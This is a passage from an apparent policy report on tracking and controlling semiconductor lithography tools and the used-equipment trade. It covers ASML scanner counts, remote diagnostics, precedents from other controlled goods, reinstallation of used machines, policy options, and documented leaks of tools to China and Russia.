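Anyone can check ASML's total against its past sales. The company shipped 18 EUV scanners in 2018 and 26 in 2019 (Shilov, *ASML Ramps Up EUV Scanners Production*, 2020). Asia Business Daily's *'Super Eul' ASML Sold 42 EUV Machines Last Year* (2022) gives the figures for 2020 and 2021, and ASML's *Financial performance* gives those for 2024 and 2025. heise online's *Lithography systems* (2025) reports that ASML sold nine more scanners in 2023 than in 2024, so adding nine to the 2024 figure gives the one for 2023.

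| Year | EUV scanners |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 18 |
| 2019 | 26 |
| 2020 | 31 |
| 2021 | 42 |
| 2022 | 40 |
| 2023 | 53 |
| 2024 | 44 |
| 2025 | 48 |
| Total | 302 |

That leaves 38 of the 340 for the years before 2018 and the first months of 2026, which is plausible. But the sum is too rough to show whether one machine is missing. In 2022 ASML shipped 54 EUV scanners but counted only 40 as sold, because it recorded some sales only after the customer had accepted the machine. The total changes by 14 depending on which figure is used for that year.

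A better check would be for an auditor to ask each customer for the serial numbers of its EUV machines and compare the combined list with ASML's 314. Only a handful of companies use EUV in production, among them TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron, and a few research centres also have machines. A false list from ASML would then go unnoticed only if a customer lied too. The auditor could also visit the fabs to confirm that the machines are there, and trace the main modules of the 26 retired ones.

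Neither government is known to have arranged such an audit. It would take a few months at most, would not require the US officials to reveal their sources, and would give ASML a better defence than its own document. Gore-Langton relays Bloomberg's remark that ASML was left to prove a negative. That fairly describes the public argument, but inspectors could very nearly prove the negative for whole machines made by ASML.

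### What a connected machine reveals

ASML's claim to notice any interruption depends on remote diagnostics. A modern scanner has thousands of sensors, and its software logs temperatures, pressures, laser energy, stage movements, error codes and the number of wafers exposed. The scanner can send some of these logs to the vendor through a gateway the fab controls. The fab usually holds back its recipes and anything that would reveal a customer's chip design. ASML has said it can't access customers' proprietary data.

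The vendor uses the logs to predict failures. ASML reports that its support engineers now use AI for machine diagnostics to make preventive maintenance more efficient. The same data show whether a scanner is running, how heavily it is used and whether someone has changed a module. With wafer counts from every scanner in a fab, a vendor could estimate the fab's output fairly well. Those counts would not show whether the wafers held AI processors or phone chips.

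Diagnostics are weaker evidence of location. A network address shows where the fab's gateway connects to the internet, and the owner can route the traffic through another site. A lost connection could mean a power cut, a network fault, planned maintenance or a theft, so the vendor has to phone the customer or send someone to find out. ASML can do that quickly because there are only 314 EUV scanners and it already has engineers in most of the fabs.

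A visiting engineer can also read the plate and see the tools nearby, which the logs don't cover. Some customers do part of the servicing themselves, so the vendor visits them less often. *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a May 2024 Bloomberg report carried by the Bangkok Post, describes joint service contracts under which chipmakers such as TSMC do some routine maintenance and have access to their machines' systems.

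If a customer refuses the connection, the vendor still gets data when its engineers visit and copy the logs. Immersion scanners can run for months between visits, so the vendor may not learn about a change of use until long after it happened.

Fab A's stepper may never have had a network connection. Many machines from the 1990s keep a short error log on their own computer, which an engineer reads on site. A regulator could require owners to attach a sealed box with a motion sensor and a power meter, which would show when the machine ran and whether anyone had moved it. But the owner of an unsanctioned fab would probably refuse to attach one.

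### Whether vendors can disable a machine remotely

In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. Two of the sources said ASML had reassured the Dutch government about this ability when officials asked about the threat. According to the Bangkok Post's version of the story, ASML could force a shut-off through its regular servicing and updates. The South China Morning Post's version, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, attributes the ability to both companies.

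ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Two days after the report, Taiwan's technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, told a lawmaker that remote shutdown "can be done". But he was speaking of any machinery "linked online" and did not describe a particular function in ASML's scanners (Bloomberg, *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off*, 2024). TNW (2024) pointed out that ASML's software controls all its lithography systems and speculated that some of it might be a kill switch.

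The reports are credible, since a company that writes the control software and delivers updates could surely write an update that stops the machine. However, nobody has publicly demonstrated such a shut-off. The reports also cover only EUV scanners, so they are no reason to assume that ASML can disable the immersion scanners in SMIC's fabs.

Whether the shut-off would work also depends on its design. If ASML has to send a command, whoever seizes the fab can block it by unplugging the network cable first. If the machine instead needs a fresh code from ASML every month or so, unplugging the cable would only delay the shut-off until the current code expires. It is unclear from the reports which design ASML uses. Bloomberg's sources also said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, so a captured fab would struggle to keep them running under either design.

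Remote disabling could stop production within minutes at a known fab with connected machines, but it would do nothing to Fab A. It could also make other machines harder to monitor, because a customer who fears a shut-off has a good reason to refuse the connection. Attackers who broke into the vendor's network might be able to use the same function, so even friendly chipmakers have a reason to object.

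### Three precedents

**Machine tools that lock when moved.** In the 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Japanese makers of advanced machine tools later began fitting them with relocation sensors. If someone moves the machine, the sensor trips and the controls won't start. The owner has to call the maker, which checks the new site and the user before unlocking the machine.

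Unlike remote diagnostics, this design works without a network and makes an honest owner report the move. But it did not stop Russian arms makers from acquiring foreign machine tools through third countries after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Many machines have no sensor, and a skilled technician may be able to replace the controls of one that does. There is no public count of the diversions the locks have prevented.

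Such a lock would work better on a scanner than it does on a milling machine, because a scanner's software is more complex, its parts depend on one another's calibration, and few people outside the vendor could rebuild the controls. ASML could build the lock into new machines at little cost. Its engineers would need the owner's consent to install the lock on immersion scanners already in China, and SMIC has no reason to agree.

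**Pill presses.** Anyone who sells a pill press in the United States has to report the sale to the Drug Enforcement Administration, with the make, model and serial number. The written report is due within 15 days of shipment, and imports and exports need a report 15 days in advance. The rule is meant to find people who press fentanyl into counterfeit medicines. Like old steppers, pill presses are fairly common, last for decades and have many lawful owners.

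The results have been poor. The agency has seized tens of millions of fentanyl pills a year, and Mexican traffickers press many of them where the American rule does not apply. Small presses also enter the country in pieces or under false descriptions. In January 2024 eBay agreed to pay $59 million, without admitting liability, to settle government claims that it had failed to keep records and report sales of thousands of presses on its site. The case shows that a marketplace that does not regard itself as the seller can become the main gap in a reporting system. A system for chipmaking tools would need to explicitly require used-tool dealers and auction sites to report.

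**Nuclear equipment.** A country can sign an Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency drew up the model text in 1997, after inspectors found a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq. Once its protocol is in force, a country reports its exports of listed nuclear equipment every three months, with the quantity, date and intended place of use. The IAEA can ask the importing country to confirm these details, and the protocol also gives IAEA inspectors wider access to sites.

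More than 140 countries now have a protocol in force, so states will evidently agree to report routinely on sensitive equipment if the recipient keeps the reports confidential. The agency can then compare two governments' accounts of the same shipment and ask about any difference. On their own, the reports are a poor way to find a hidden plant. Intelligence services and an opposition group exposed Iran's enrichment plants, and North Korea has never had a protocol in force. The reports also cover exports of specialised equipment but omit domestic sales and most general-purpose goods.

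For chipmaking tools, the best model for matching reports is the IAEA's system, and the best for detecting when a tool has been moved is the machine-tool lock. Discouragingly, the closest match for Fab A is the pill-press rule.

### A register of 340 machines and a register of 10,000

A register of EUV scanners would have about 340 entries, covering one vendor (ASML) and a few dozen sites. An inspector who checked five machines a day could see all 314 working ones in 63 days, plus travel. If 1% of the entries were wrong, investigators could follow up all three or four of them. An inspector would find a stolen scanner missing at the next visit, and ASML would probably have noticed already.

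Nobody knows how many old steppers still exist. If a register listed 10,000, spread over universities, small fabs, dealers' warehouses and closed plants, the same inspector would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years, to check them all, not counting travel. An error rate of 1% would mean 100 wrong entries, nearly all of them innocent results of typing mistakes, bankruptcies and machines that someone scrapped without telling anyone. The wrong entry for Fab A's stepper would be mixed in with these.

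Inspecting a random sample doesn't solve the problem. If inspectors visit n machines out of N, and m of the machines have gone missing, their chance of finding at least one gap is roughly

chance = 1 − (1 − n/N)^m

If inspectors visit 500 of 10,000 steppers at random, they have an over 99% chance of discovering that at least one is missing when 100 are. If only Fab A's stepper is missing, the chance falls to 5%. A sample can therefore show that a register is unreliable, but it will rarely find the one false entry that matters. Even when it does, inspectors learn only that the stepper is not at its recorded location, and they still have to find it.

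The stock of ordinary lithography machines also grows quickly. ASML's annual figures show that it sold 374 DUV systems in 2024 and another 279 in 2025. The 2024 sales alone exceed the number of its EUV scanners now in use. These totals include machines with older types of light source, and Nikon and Canon sell additional machines.

Immersion scanners fall between these extremes. There are many more of them than EUV scanners, but they are large, expensive and mostly made by ASML, which keeps good records. A register of them is practical wherever the owners cooperate. In China, it would rely mostly on what ASML knows, which should still be enough to estimate how many machines Fab B could have.

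For old steppers, it is more realistic to record machines as they change hands, starting with those on the market now, and accept that most will stay unlisted for years. Reports from vendors would not be enough, because Fab A is more likely to buy from a dealer or another fab. ASML itself sold only 38 used lithography systems in 2024 and 27 in 2025 (ASML, 2026).

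## How used machines are sold and reinstalled

ASML's few dozen used machines a year are a small part of the used-equipment trade. SurplusGLOBAL, a South Korean dealer, has traded more than 60,000 used tools in 26 years, or about 2,300 a year, according to Digital Today's *SurplusGlobal unveils SemiMarket at SEMICON KOREA 2026*. A system for tracking changes of ownership has to record each sale while someone is still documenting what the machine is and where it is going.

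### The size of the market

Estimates of the size of the used-equipment market differ by a factor of almost five. *The Potential Role of the Secondary Market for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, an MIT study (Namdar and Saénz, 2024), puts used sales at 5 to 10% of new sales historically. The industry association SEMI (2026) counted $135.1 billion of new equipment sales in 2025, which would imply a used market of $7 billion to $14 billion. Two market-research reports give figures outside that range. LP Information's *Global Second-hand Semiconductor Equipment Market Growth 2026-2032* (2026) gives $4.3 billion for 2025, and Stratistics MRC's *Semiconductor Equipment Refurbishment Market Forecasts to 2034* gives $20.1 billion for refurbishment alone in 2026. The higher figure may include work on machines that never change owner. None of these estimates gives the number of machines sold,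 which a tracking system would need.

ASML sold 27 used systems and 300 new ones in 2025, a used-to-new ratio of 9%. In the first half of 2026 it sold 17 used and 153 new, a ratio of 11% (ASML, 2026). The ratio by value must be much smaller, because the new machines include EUV scanners.

Most of the trade is in old tools. Tools for 200 mm wafers make up 79% of the refurbishment market, and China accounts for nearly 58% of it, according to GII Research, which sells market studies. Many 200 mm tools date from the 1990s and early 2000s.

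### What used machines cost

Dealers rarely publish prices. As a rough guide, a working 200 mm KrF stepper costs from several hundred thousand dollars to a few million dollars, depending on its condition and who refurbished it. A used immersion scanner can cost more than $10 million, and an old furnace can cost less than $100,000.

Competition between buyers can raise prices a lot. About 40 buyers from Asia, the United States and Europe took part in SurplusGLOBAL's first online auction, which was for equipment used to package and test chips. The company said the price was 70% above previous levels, Digital Today reports.

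Chinese demand for used Japanese tools drew news coverage in 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage. The price of a Canon stepper built in 1995 had reportedly risen from $100,000 in 2014 to $1.7 million. Today's shortage comes mainly from chipmakers expanding to meet demand for AI. New tools now take 12 to 24 months to arrive, according to TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026), so buying a used machine can save a year or more.

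But used machines are also getting scarce. 김 (2026) reports in *신규도 중고도 없다”…中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회* that Samsung and SK Hynix now keep many tools they would once have sold, and use them for older chips or packaging. New fabs in India and Vietnam are competing with Chinese buyers for the rest. Mobile World Live, citing the Financial Times, reports that the two Korean companies had already been storing used machines since 2022 because they feared breaching American export controls.

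### Who sells them

Equipment makers run the most orderly part of the used-machine trade. ASML has bought back unwanted PAS 5500 machines since 1997, and it refurbishes and resells them, according to ASML's *Refurbished systems*. Lam Research and Kokusai Electric also refurbish tools.

Independent dealers vary greatly in size. SurplusGLOBAL trades with more than 4,000 companies and has a six-storey site with 68,000 square metres of floor space, according to Lee in *World's No.1 Used Semiconductor Distributor 'Surplus Global' Settles in Yongin*. Others are one-person brokers who never take possession of a machine. Brokers often hide the buyer and seller from each other, because they could lose their commission if the two dealt directly. Namdar and Saénz searched nine sales platforms and found 177 lithography tools, but only 36 listings gave a location.

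Fabs lease some machines from leasing firms, typically for several years. When a lease ends, the fab may buy the machine, extend the lease or return the machine for the leasing firm to sell. During the lease, the firm has good reason to know the machine's serial number and location because the machine is its security, but that reason ends when the firm sells it.

Bankruptcies put whole production lines up for sale at once. A trustee or bank wants the best price for creditors, so it advertises widely and often publishes an inventory. But by then the engineers who ran the machines may have left, and maintenance records and software can go missing. After the German memory maker Qimonda failed in 2009, Texas Instruments bought a large set of its 300 mm tools for $172.5 million and used them to equip a fab in Texas.

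That purchase is an exception to what executives told Namdar and Saénz, who concluded that large companies rarely buy used tools for production and that most buyers are in research or education. Their conclusion rests partly on seven interviews, and it fits poorly with China's large share of the market and with 김's account of Chinese chipmakers using second-hand tools to make up for restricted supplies.

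Fabs also sell directly to each other. *TSMC To Sell Equipment To New Foundry JV* (LaPedus) reports that in 2025 TSMC agreed to sell tools to VSMC, a new fab venture in Singapore, for $71 million to $73 million. TrendForce (2025) puts TSMC's expected gain at $22 million to $24 million, which implies a book value of about $49 million. The buyer, price and expected gain are therefore public, but there is no public list of the machines.

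### From one fab to the next

Suppose a fab closes a 200 mm line and sells a KrF stepper and a diffusion furnace (a tube furnace that spreads atoms such as phosphorus into silicon). Such closures are common. For example, TSMC is ending production on 150 mm wafers and consolidating its 200 mm lines, according to Reuters' *TSMC to phase out 6-inch wafer production over two years* (2025). Several people handle each machine on its way to the next fab, but their records are seldom combined.

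| Stage | Who knows about the machine | Usual record | Where the record stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to sell | Owner, accountants, any lender | Asset list with serial number and book value | The owner closes the entry after the sale |
| Decommissioning | Fab engineers, moving contractor, sometimes the vendor | Last test results, decontamination certificate | Seller's files, with copies for the buyer |
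| Dealer or auction | Dealer, auctioneer, any brokers | Listing, contract, invoice | The next buyer in the chain |
| Storage | Warehouse, insurer | Stock list | The warehouse door |
| Refurbishment | Vendor or independent workshop | Parts replaced, test report, warranty | The workshop's customer |
| Export | Carrier, customs, sometimes a licensing office | Declaration with description, value and recipient | The declared recipient |
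| Installation | New owner, installers | Installation report, permits for gases | The new fab |
| Requalification | New owner, its chip customers | Measurements on test wafers | The new fab and its customers |

Before switching off the stepper, engineers print test wafers for the buyer to compare with wafers printed after reinstallation. They copy the calibration settings, remove the fluorine mixture from the laser, drain the cooling water and clamp the moving stages. Movers then pack the modules in sealed crates, often with indicators that show whether anyone has tipped or dropped them.

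The furnace's main hazard is the toxic phosphorus or arsenic residue it may contain. A contractor flushes the gas lines, removes the quartz tube and certifies that the machine is safe to handle. The certificate usually identifies the machine and the site it came from, so an investigator could use it to trace a furnace back to that site, but it doesn't have to give the furnace's final destination.

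SurplusGLOBAL's online platform has helped sellers with a listing's title, description, photographs and suggested price, SEMI reports. A listing can have all of these without a serial number. Namdar and Saénz note that vendors also give identical items different product numbers, and that descriptions change as goods pass between traders. The same stepper may therefore appear in two listings, or a single listing may cover several steppers.

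In storage, the stepper has no power and sends no data to its vendor. It may stay there for years, or its owner may sell it for parts. SurplusGLOBAL has dismantled about 60 tools for parts and plans to dismantle another 200 to 300 in 2026, according to SEMI.

If ASML refurbishes the stepper, its engineers take it apart into modules, repair and test each one, and reassemble the machine to its original specification. ASML can also convert it to a different model during this work, so an investigator who searches only for the original model name could lose track of it even if everyone involved has acted honestly.

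An independent workshop can do much the same for the furnace, usually with less specialised staff. It replaces worn heating elements, temperature sensors and gas valves, and may swap the old controller for an industrial computer. Afterwards, little except the frame may be original, so a serial number identifies a furnace much less reliably than it does a stepper.

Exporting a used machine requires a customs declaration but, for most destinations, no licence. The exporter declares the machine's description, value and recipient, and customs officers have little reason to ask which fab will eventually use it. If the recipient is a dealer, the official records may end at the dealer's warehouse.

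### Reinstalling a stepper and a furnace

A stepper needs a floor with very little vibration and an air temperature held to within a fraction of a degree. Installers unclamp the stages, align the laser with the lens and print patterns at many focus and light-dose settings. They use these patterns to measure the lens's errors, then adjust the optics to reduce them. An experienced team with the original settings might finish in several weeks. Without those settings, or with a lens that moved in transit, the work could take months or fail.

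An ordinary fab must also match the stepper to its other lithography tools, so that layers printed on different machines line up. The tolerance is roughly a third of the smallest feature, or about 60 nm at the 180 nm node. At the 7 nm node, it is a few nanometres.

Fab A could avoid most of this matching by printing every layer on the same stepper. A small fab with one machine therefore has less matching to do than a commercial plant with ten, but a single breakdown would stop production.

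The control software can also reveal where a used machine has gone. The vendor's licence may not pass automatically to a new owner, so an honest buyer will often contact the vendor about the licence or for support, and the vendor then learns the machine's new location. The owner of Fab A could keep using whatever software is already on the stepper's computer without contacting the vendor.

A furnace is simpler to reinstall, and a competent university laboratory can do it. Technicians connect power, cooling, exhaust and gases, fit a clean quartz tube and measure the temperature along it. They then grow an oxide film on test wafers and check its thickness. If the film is too thin, they can raise the temperature or leave the wafers in for longer.

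A buyer who can't find a used furnace can buy a new one. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights estimates that Chinese chipmaking tools can cost 20% to 30% less than comparable foreign ones (*Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks*).

Before using either machine for normal production, a fab must requalify it by showing that it makes wafers within the required limits. The fab checks line width, alignment and defects for the stepper, and film thickness and contamination for the furnace. A maker of car chips may also need its customers to approve the change, which creates a record outside the fab. An unsanctioned fab that uses its own chips doesn't need this approval, so it wouldn't create that record.

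### What the used market offers Fab A and Fab B

Fab A could buy its whole line second-hand. Besides the stepper, it would need a track, furnaces, an implanter, etchers, cleaning baths and measuring tools, perhaps 40 machines in all. People who can make the machines work together may be harder to find than the machines themselves. Dealers can supply some of this help. For example, SurplusGLOBAL advertised on-site consulting and global logistics for its stand at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2026 (SurplusGLOBAL's *We are participating in SEMICON CHINA 2026* (2025)).

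The mix of tools Fab A orders could expose it. An established fab usually buys a used tool to replace one or to relieve a bottleneck. A new company that orders one of nearly everything is probably building a line, and a dealer who supplies several of the machines will notice. Universities and honest start-ups also buy this way, so the pattern would justify questioning the buyer but little more. The owner could also split the orders among several companies, but this would require more contracts and leave more people knowing something about the project.

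The immersion scanners matter most for Fab B. ASML's refurbished range now includes early TWINSCAN NXT machines, which are immersion scanners. They align layers less precisely than newer models, which would reduce the output of a 7 nm process somewhat. Even so, four of them could support up to 10,000 wafers a month, at the 2,500 per scanner used earlier to estimate capacity from a register.

Export licensing can keep such a scanner out of China, but it can't stop a Chinese maker of car chips from selling one to Fab B, which would still have to reinstall and match it. Controls on used furnaces would do almost nothing to hinder Fab B, since Chinese toolmakers can supply new ones.

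### Options for control and what they cost

The mildest option is to make sellers of lithography tools report each sale, including the serial number, the buyer and seller, and the delivery address. Only 177 of the 7,927 listings that Namdar and Saénz collected, or about 2%, were for lithography tools, so the rule would not affect most of the trade. They limited their search to 2010 onwards, which may have excluded some of the old steppers that would suit Fab A, but lithography's share would probably still be small with those included.

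A truthful report of Fab A's purchase would identify the buyer and the address, but it would not stop the sale. Makers of older chips would pay for an hour or two of paperwork per machine and would have to trust officials with information about their expansion plans. A compulsory wait before shipping could cost them more. A fab replacing a broken stepper, for example, may lose two weeks of production if shipment is delayed by two weeks. Officials could avoid most of that cost by requiring the report before shipment but letting sellers ship without waiting for a reply. The reporting duty would have to cover leasing firms, trustees and fabs that sell directly, or sales would move to whoever was exempt.

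Governments could also license dealers and require them to check buyers, keep records and admit inspectors. The ten largest sellers of used equipment had about 71% of revenue in 2023, according to GII Korea, so licensing those ten would cover most of the market by value. Small dealers would pay far more per sale to comply. If compliance cost each dealer $200,000 a year, a dealer with 2,000 sales would spend $100 per sale, while a broker with ten sales would spend $20,000 per sale, which could exceed the profit on an old furnace. Some small brokers would close, leaving makers of older chips with fewer sellers and probably higher prices. Others would keep selling without a licence, and Fab A would try to buy from them.

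Vendor buy-back would return more used machines to the companies that know them best. A strict version would require owners to sell old lithography tools only to the vendor. If vendors had to buy 500 tools a year at an average of $1 million each, they would need $500 million a year before refurbishment costs. They would also need far more workshop space. As the only permitted buyer and the only seller, a vendor could pay makers of older chips less for their old machines and charge them more for replacements.

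A right of first refusal would do less harm. The owner would find a buyer in the usual way, and the vendor could then match the price within, say, ten days. The seller would lose time but no money. The vendor would learn of every honestly reported sale, including those it let through, and could buy a machine itself to keep it from a suspicious buyer. But ASML would have little commercial reason to buy a worn-out stepper, so a government that wanted this protection would probably have to pay.

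Certified destruction is the only one of these measures that permanently removes a machine from the market. It would also be the most expensive for legitimate chipmakers if it applied to every retired stepper. Sellers would lose the resale value, and buyers would have to wait for new machines that cost several times as much. Fabs that still run the same model would lose a source of spare parts.

Certified destruction costs much less for machines that have no buyer. Digital Today reports that sellers often scrap stored tools, and in those cases certification adds only the cost of a witness. For a stepper that could be resold, a government could reduce the loss by paying the owner to destroy only the projection lens. The laser, stages and electronics could still be used as spares, but anyone trying to rebuild the stepper would need another lens made for the same model. Destroying a single part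 wouldn't work for a furnace, because a workshop can replace almost any part of it.

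## Where controls on used equipment and parts have leaked

In this section, a leak is any case where equipment reached a user the controls were meant to keep it from, whether or not anyone broke the law. Few of the known leaks involved smuggled machines. More often, a company legally bought a tool or part that was then used for a purpose the controls were meant to prevent. Investigators can pursue illegal sales, but stopping the legal ones requires a change in the rules.

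The cases fall into five types. The tool may not be on the control list, or the buyer may be missing from the list of restricted companies. A lawful owner may pass on or share a machine after delivery. Goods may travel through a third country. And someone who can't buy a machine may be able to buy its parts.

### Soviet purchases in the 1970s and 1980s

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls, including those on chipmaking equipment, through a committee called CoCom. Soviet buyers still obtained a good deal of this equipment. In the late 1970s a West German businessman, Werner Bruchhausen, controlled a group of companies in southern California that bought American high-technology equipment and sent it through Western Europe to the Soviet bloc. The companies had assured the manufacturers that the goods would stay in the United States.

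The exports were illegal, and American courts convicted two of Bruchhausen's associates. In 1992, however, a federal appeals court overturned his own convictions for wire fraud. The manufacturers had received the full price, and the court held that their interest in keeping their goods out of the Soviet bloc was not "property" under the fraud law.

US intelligence estimated in 1985 that bought and stolen Western technology had helped the Soviet Union cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. Nobody could check that estimate, and the officials behind it wanted tighter controls. Soviet fabs still struggled to make advanced chips in volume, partly because they lacked a steady supply of parts, service and pure chemicals for the machines they had acquired.

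The weak point was the buyer's statement about where the goods would end up. The seller had little reason to doubt a customer in California, and nobody checked on the goods after the sale.

### Old tools sold openly to Russia and China

In the late 2000s, the Russian chipmaker Angstrem-T bought most of a production line from a plant that the American chipmaker AMD was converting in Dresden. The 200 mm equipment could make chips at about 130 nm. The sale was lawful and involved no deception, and the United States did not put Angstrem-T on its Entity List until 2016.

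Angstrem-T kept the purchased equipment in storage for years while it looked for money and finished a building near Moscow. The plant never reached large-scale production, and the company went bankrupt in 2019 with large debts to a Russian state bank. Its tools were slightly more advanced than Fab A would need, and it had official backing and no need to hide. This is some evidence that a used line is easier to buy than to run, although a project this large also had commercial problems that a small fab making one kind of chip might avoid.

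Used Japanese tools went to China just as openly. The 1995 Canon stepper mentioned earlier was part of this trade, and traders said in 2021 that most of the machines they sold were going to Chinese buyers. The steppers were too old to be on the control lists. They let Chinese companies make more simple chips, which the controls did not then aim to prevent. It is hard to call this trade a leak in the 2021 rules unless governments later decide that old steppers matter, and by then the machines will already be in China.

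### A contrast: new implanters sent through Korea

The best-documented case involves new machines. In September 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, told the American toolmaker Applied Materials that it needed a licence to send certain equipment to SMIC. In December it added SMIC to the Entity List. Until then, Applied Materials had built ion implanters in Massachusetts and exported them directly to SMIC. The company then began sending partly built machines, with nearly all the remaining parts, to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished and tested them before shipping them to China.

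Between March 2021 and June 2022, the company sent equipment for 54 implanters by this route and tried to send equipment for two more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026). The goods were worth about $126 million in all.

Applied Materials' compliance staff had reasoned that enough work in Korea would turn the implanters into foreign products. They had borrowed this test from customs law, and US export rules don't contain it. Under those rules the implanters were still American, because production had begun in the United States and practically every part had come from there. The company had also applied for licences, but it feared losing SMIC to foreign competitors while it waited. The day after BIS's first warning, a manager told employees that the Korean project had to go into "hyper drive".

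SMIC had told Applied Materials' leaders that implanters were the bottleneck in expanding one of its plants, so the shipments let a known fab grow. The shipments were illegal, and Applied Materials admitted the conduct. It agreed to pay $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The company told Freifeld and Ward of Reuters that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their own inquiries.

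The penalty came more than three and a half years after the last completed shipment, and nothing in the order would get the implanters back. Even so, investigators could expect a far worse result with used tools. In this case they had SMIC's orders, the shipping papers, the licence applications and the internal emails, almost all from a single company with a compliance department. A used implanter sold through several brokers would leave a less complete record.

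### Buyers that officials had not yet listed

Between 2022 and 2024, several young Chinese chip companies bought foreign tools on a large scale. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained sales figures for its report *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025) from the five leading toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Three of the young companies, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five toolmakers.

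The committee links all three companies to Huawei, which was already on the Entity List. The three were not added until December 2024. Until then, American toolmakers could sell them a great deal of equipment without a licence.

Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's revenue from Chinese companies that were restricted when they bought fell by about $900 million, while its revenue from all the companies that were under restrictions by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suggests that Lam may have redirected sales to substitute buyers. It did not look for illegal conduct and accuses no toolmaker of any, so on this evidence the sales are an example of a lawful gap in the controls.

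*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that the whole Huawei network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, which would have made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half of this equipment came from American companies. The estimate depends on which companies belong to the network, which outsiders can't determine with certainty.

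The purchases gave Huawei room to expand, but it is also unclear from the weak public evidence how much the new fabs have added to its supply of AI processors. SMIC was still their main manufacturer in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues. US officials thought Huawei could make no more than 200,000 such chips in 2025, while one outside estimate was four times as high.

In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule within weeks as part of a trade truce with China. Even in force, the rule would not have covered a listed company's sister companies if their common parent was not on the list. For example, a single state-owned investment company in Shenzhen owns SwaySure, Pengxinxu and a third chipmaker, Pengxinwei, which the United States listed in December 2022, two years before the other two.

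In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to Congress, the former US official McGuire (2025) named more unlisted fabs with ties to Huawei, SMIC and the memory makers. Some of the Huawei fabs are across the street from listed ones. He also named new SMIC sites that the company describes as 28 nm plants, but said there was evidence of work on more advanced nodes there. In 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP drew attention to Huali, a chipmaker that was not on the Entity List and that Reuters had reported was preparing a 7 nm line in Shanghai. The committee warned that the fab might have all its tools before the United States and its allies agreed to restrict it.

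Some sales to restricted companies are not leaks, because officials knowingly allowed them. After BIS listed SMIC in 2020, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates up to the end of 2024. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. Better tracking would not have stopped the exports that BIS approved.

### Scanners that most Chinese fabs could buy

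In late 2023 the Netherlands restricted sales of ASML's newest immersion scanners to all buyers in China. Most Chinese fabs could still buy the older 1980i, because the American restriction on it covered only sales to advanced fabs. The House committee found that Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for two of the newer models fell to zero.

McGuire puts China's purchases of immersion scanners at about 90 in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. He counts them among the machines that will form the core of China's AI chip production, although many of the buyers run ordinary fabs. If nine of the 90 ended up on 7 nm lines, they could process about 22,500 wafers a month (at the 2,500 per scanner used earlier), which would be enough to make Fab B a large producer.

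ASML sold these machines new and lawfully, but each can later change owners inside China as used equipment. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that controls should depend on what a scanner can produce, not on what its buyer declares. The proposal would have stopped the 1980i sales, but it would affect machines already delivered only through its restrictions on servicing.

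### Two buildings and a bridge

Many of these proposals stem from a fear that a lawful buyer will pass its tools to a restricted fab. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that one aim of the MATCH Act's sponsors is to stop companies from buying tools for older plants and later moving them to advanced ones.

Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs connected by a wafer bridge, an enclosed overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. One building is on the Entity List and works on advanced chips. The other is officially for older processes and could import many tools that the first could not. With the bridge, the two can operate as a single fab without moving any tools.

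Patel and colleagues document that a bridge connects the two buildings and that the buildings differ in legal status. They infer that restricted wafers cross the bridge to use tools in the unlisted building, which is reasonable because fabs build such bridges to share capacity. If an American tool in the unlisted building processed advanced wafers, its use would probably break the end-use rule. But the toolmaker would be liable only if it knew or should have known about the use, and no public enforcement case has established what happened.

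The public record contains suspicions, some of them strong, about transfers after delivery, but hardly any case in which a particular machine was traced from a permitted Chinese fab to a forbidden one. We would expect few documented cases even if such transfers were common, because sales inside China leave so little record.

### Russia, and the Korean halt

Russia's chipmakers own old Western lithography tools and have had to find parts for them since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Dutch press reports in 2024 described parts for older ASML machines reaching Russia through intermediaries, many of them in China. Shipping such parts from the European Union without a license would violate EU sanctions. If a Chinese dealer sold parts that were already in China, European law would be much harder to apply. The parts would help Russian fabs keep making simple chips, some of which may go into weapons,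 but would not enable those fabs to move to a more advanced node.

In a related case in 2025, a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML to three years in prison for passing sensitive chip-industry information to Russia. The evidence was much firmer than for the parts, but the case concerned files, which a register of machines would not cover.

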